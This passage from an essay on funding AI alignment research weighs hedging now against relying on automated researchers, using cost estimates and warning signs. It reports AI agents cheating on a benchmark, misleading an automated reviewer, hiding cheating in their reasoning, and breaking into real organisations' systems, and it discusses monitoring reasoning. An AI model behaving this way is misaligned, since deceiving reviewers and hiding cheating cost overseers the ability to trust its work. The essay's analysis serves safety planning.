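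That comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had one attempt and couldn't see how their ideas performed, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat it as a direct contest. The price difference is harder to dismiss, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees and the researchers received $150.

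The kind of problem the agents solved matters more for the hedge. Every failure concerned a language model and already had public tests. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive RL on other tasks, which the mixed path would involve.

The agents also relied heavily on published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one known technique. Without the survey of earlier work, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, though each figure comes from a single run. An agent asked to find a reward function that makes a simulated creature care about others would have little earlier work to draw on and no standard test to score itself on.

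A funder who expects automated researchers to do most of the work therefore has a reason to pay for some human work first. A small team could write tests and publish early failures for the automated researchers to build on. The team would need several tests for each problem, because Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned to a single test didn't generalise.

### Whether language models can align their successors

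The most ambitious version of waiting is to make language models trustworthy and then have them solve alignment for whatever replaces them. Chen and colleagues ran an experiment fairly close to this, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best set of around 2,400 examples brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the model being trained was also a language model, and it had already had some training on alignment-related examples.

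Byrnes doubts that this will extend to a new paradigm. He welcomes help from language models, but in *Foom & Doom 1* he expects them to remain research tools, like a code editor, rather than become independent researchers. He is more pessimistic about help from the new systems themselves, which might only try to impress people. He thinks that once such systems could contribute to alignment research at all, they would find it much easier to invent superintelligence.

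The August results count against the first part of this. The agents chose their own methods, ran the experiments and kept improving, and giving them a human researcher's idea to start from didn't help. But they did this only where they could measure their success with a score, so the results provide little evidence about the conceptual work Byrnes has in mind.

A reader suggested to Byrnes that powerful and relatively harmless language models would greatly help make RL agents safe. He replied that powerful humans could do that work today and overwhelmingly choose not to. He estimates that perhaps 1,000 times as much money and effort goes into making RL agents more capable as into making them safe, and he sees no reason for AI labour to be divided differently.

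He is probably right about what will happen by default, but a funder doesn't have to follow it. At $4 an hour, $1 million buys 250,000 hours of work, which is what 125 people do in a year, not counting the cost of chips. A small minority who wanted this research done could get a great deal of it.

They would still have to tell good research from bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a programme of this kind could fail even if no AI sabotages it. Much of alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so the results could look compelling but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The researchers would then go ahead with mistaken confidence, whereas if they had found no solution, they would know not to.

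Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 recorded attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a banned plan. Clear rules and numerical scores made the cheating fairly easy to catch. Cheating may be worse when agents work in groups, since another Anthropic study found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

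People who understand RL agents would therefore still have to write the tests and judge the results, and a funder can't hire such people at short notice.

### The case for starting now

#### Work that has to happen in order

Some research can't go faster with more staff, because each stage needs the results of the one before. Ord calls this serial depth. Byrnes's work is an example. In a 2026 interview on the podcast *Doom Debates*, he said he had spent years trying to work out how human social instincts operate, and the previous six months relating what he learned to RL. Someone would then have to turn the ideas into a reward function, train agents on it, find out how they fail and try again. A programme with five such stages, each lasting a year, would take five years whatever its budget.

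Ord was less sure about serial depth than about his other arguments. The business examples he knew of lasted a couple of years at most, and Byrnes worked largely alone. Automated researchers might also shorten some stages. So this argument probably justifies starting a few years ahead, but not 20.

#### People and money

There is little published evidence on how long a new alignment researcher takes to become productive. The people Chen and colleagues recruited as experienced had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, which suggests that it takes a couple of years. Ord thought that an hour of early work on building up a field could perhaps produce 100 hours of later work. He also favoured early spending on skills that people could use in several ways. Training researchers in RL fits this well, because companies already use RL on language models.

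Money saved for later can also be lost. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, whose subtitle includes "we should probably be spending more now", names the FTX Foundation among the organisations crucial to reducing AI risk. That funding disappeared when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, collapsed in November 2022.

#### Why an early arrival deserves extra weight

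If dangerous AI arrives late, many people will have had time to work on it. If it arrives early, only the people working now can help. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. He compared AI that arrives soon (within 20 years) with AI that arrives later (in the 50 years after that), and assumed logarithmic returns. The value of a little extra work aimed at the early case, divided by its value if aimed at the later case, is

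(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how well-targeted today's work would be, and r is the total work the problem will have received by the time AI arrives. His colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and the middle ones give

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3

so work on the less likely case was worth about three times as much. In a second model, extra work today attracts more work tomorrow, and that reverses the answer. The later case then comes out about one and a half times as valuable, because early effort has longer to multiply.

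The inputs were very uncertain. The first model gives 0.12 with everyone's lowest estimates and 153 with everyone's highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither case beats the other by several orders of magnitude and that people may be neglecting the early case.

Suppose that experience-first systems will arrive in either five years or 20, with 20 three times as likely, and that 20 people work on the hedge throughout. The early case gets 100 researcher-years and the later one 400. If today's work suits both cases equally well, the early-to-late ratio is 1/3 × 4, or about 1.3. If the field grows so that the later case gets 2,000 researcher-years, the ratio rises to about 6.7. So at least some of the hedge should be research that would be useful within five years, even though the systems are unlikely to arrive that soon. Ord similarly argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody should be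 confident about when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters most for how people divide the work between them.

#### How much notice there would be

Byrnes's strongest reason for starting now is that he expects almost no warning. He thinks getting from the new paradigm's first clearly impressive system to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, done over zero to two years. A company with 60 researchers could do 30 person-years of work in six months, if the work divides easily.

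His reason is that an agent with no human text to learn from has to learn everything by itself, so most of the hard work is done by the time it can do anything that language models can't. He compares this to AlphaZero, which was much harder to bring to the level of a skilled player than to take from there to far beyond any human.

One reader who disagreed with the essay expects weaker versions of the new method to appear first, probably combined with language models, so that progress looks more continuous. He thinks somebody would use a far larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He also estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play in Go takes 30 to 300 times more computation. If computation grew fivefold a year, that increase would take two to three and a half years. But a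 company with a promising method could get much of it at once by renting data centres already built for language models.

Neither of them can point to a close precedent. Byrnes's estimate also depends on his belief that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers haven't found. A careful funder shouldn't base her plans on his estimate of two years, but she would be unwise to count on having five.

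### What a small early programme buys

A funder unsure how much notice she will get can treat a small team as an option, paying a modest amount now so that she can do something larger later. The figures in this example are assumptions.

Five researchers cost $1 million a year. If strong evidence appeared that the experience-first path was coming, the funder would want 60, at $12 million a year. Recruiting and training them would take her three years if she started from nothing, but only one if the first five were already there to teach the newcomers and share their tests and code.

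Suppose that by then she values a year of full-scale work at $36 million, three times its cost. Two extra years would give her a net gain of

2 × ($36 million − $12 million) = $48 million

Keeping the small team for ten years costs $10 million, so the option is worth buying if the chance of using it is above 10/48, or about 21%. That threshold is hard to meet, because a plausible probability for the path itself is only 5% to 25%, and using the option also requires the evidence to appear within ten years, while there is still time to act on it.

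But the team would also do research while it waited. If that research is worth half its cost whichever path occurs, the option's net cost is $5 million, and the chance she needs falls to about 10%. This is another reason to prefer hedges that would also help with language models.

The option's value also depends on how much notice the evidence gives:

| Time from the evidence to a dangerous system | Full-scale work with an early team | Full-scale work without one |
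|---|---|---|
| 1 year or less | None | None |
| 2 years | 1 year | None |
| 3 years | 2 years | None |
| 5 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 10 years | 9 years | 7 years |

The small team helps most with three to five years of notice. With ten years, it adds only 29% to the total. With one year or less, nobody can expand in time, and only research that is already finished helps. So Byrnes's forecast of zero to two years supports a larger programme now more than it supports a small team that is ready to grow.

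Ord thinks early research on a specific problem is useful mainly when it shows which direction to take, builds lasting skills or attracts more people. If he is right, the early team should write tests, publish the ways simple agents fail and train newcomers, since each of these does at least one of those things. Building an elaborate simulated world to match a particular company's agent can wait until the agent exists.

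### Signs that should change the split

A funder who waits should write down in advance what evidence would make her stop waiting, because each new piece is easy to explain away. The thresholds in this table are untested judgements.

| Sign | Reading in October 2026 | Possible threshold and response | Likely to appear in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training computation spent on RL | Rarely published; one estimate for leading models is 20%, but it could be over half | Over 50% at two leading developers: favour language-model projects that still work after heavy RL | Yes, if developers disclose it |
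| Continual learning in products | In use for Cursor's coding model, but not widely among frontier developers | A frontier developer updates a general model's weights from live use every week: fund safety tests for continual learners | Probably |
| General ability learned without human text | No published demonstration | An agent that began with random weights does open-ended work it never practised: expand the experience-first hedge to full size | Perhaps not |
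| Loss of readable, honest reasoning | Mostly readable, but some models have hidden cheating | Readers of the reasoning miss a fifth of deliberately planted cheating: move money towards checking actions and internal activity | Only if someone runs the test |

Leading developers may already have crossed the threshold for RL without disclosing it. Persuading them to publish RL's share of their training would cost very little, and a funder could do it before paying for any research. A high share would be evidence only for the mixed path, because they all still start with pretraining.

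Continual learning is easier to see because companies advertise it. They might use it internally first, but a product that learns from millions of customers can't stay secret for long.

A model's reasoning is an unreliable sign because it can look the same after it has stopped being honest, as it did in some of the UK AI Security Institute's cheating experiments. Developers can miss serious problems in other ways too. After its models broke into real organisations' systems, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests aimed at that behaviour. A funder who relies on this sign should pay someone to plant cheating and measure how much of it is caught by those reading the reasoning.

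A system that became generally capable without human text would be the clearest evidence for the experience-first path, but also the most likely to come too late. Byrnes expects such systems to look unimpressive and attract little attention until less than two years before superintelligence, and perhaps never to reach customers. Even then, a test might miss the ability, because an agent that keeps learning can fail a problem at first and solve it days later. If recruiting and training researchers takes three years, waiting for this demonstration amounts to not hedging against a fast transition.

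She needs earlier signs to react to, even if they are less reliable. Ineffable Intelligence's funding and hiring are already such signs. A more informative sign would be an agent trained from scratch that learns each new simulated world faster than the last, even if a language model could easily outperform it. Another would be a company that stops publishing just as its results improve.

Some signs like these will be false alarms, so the response to each should be small. Adding five people after one sign would cost $1 million a year, and she could stop paying if it turned out to be a false alarm.
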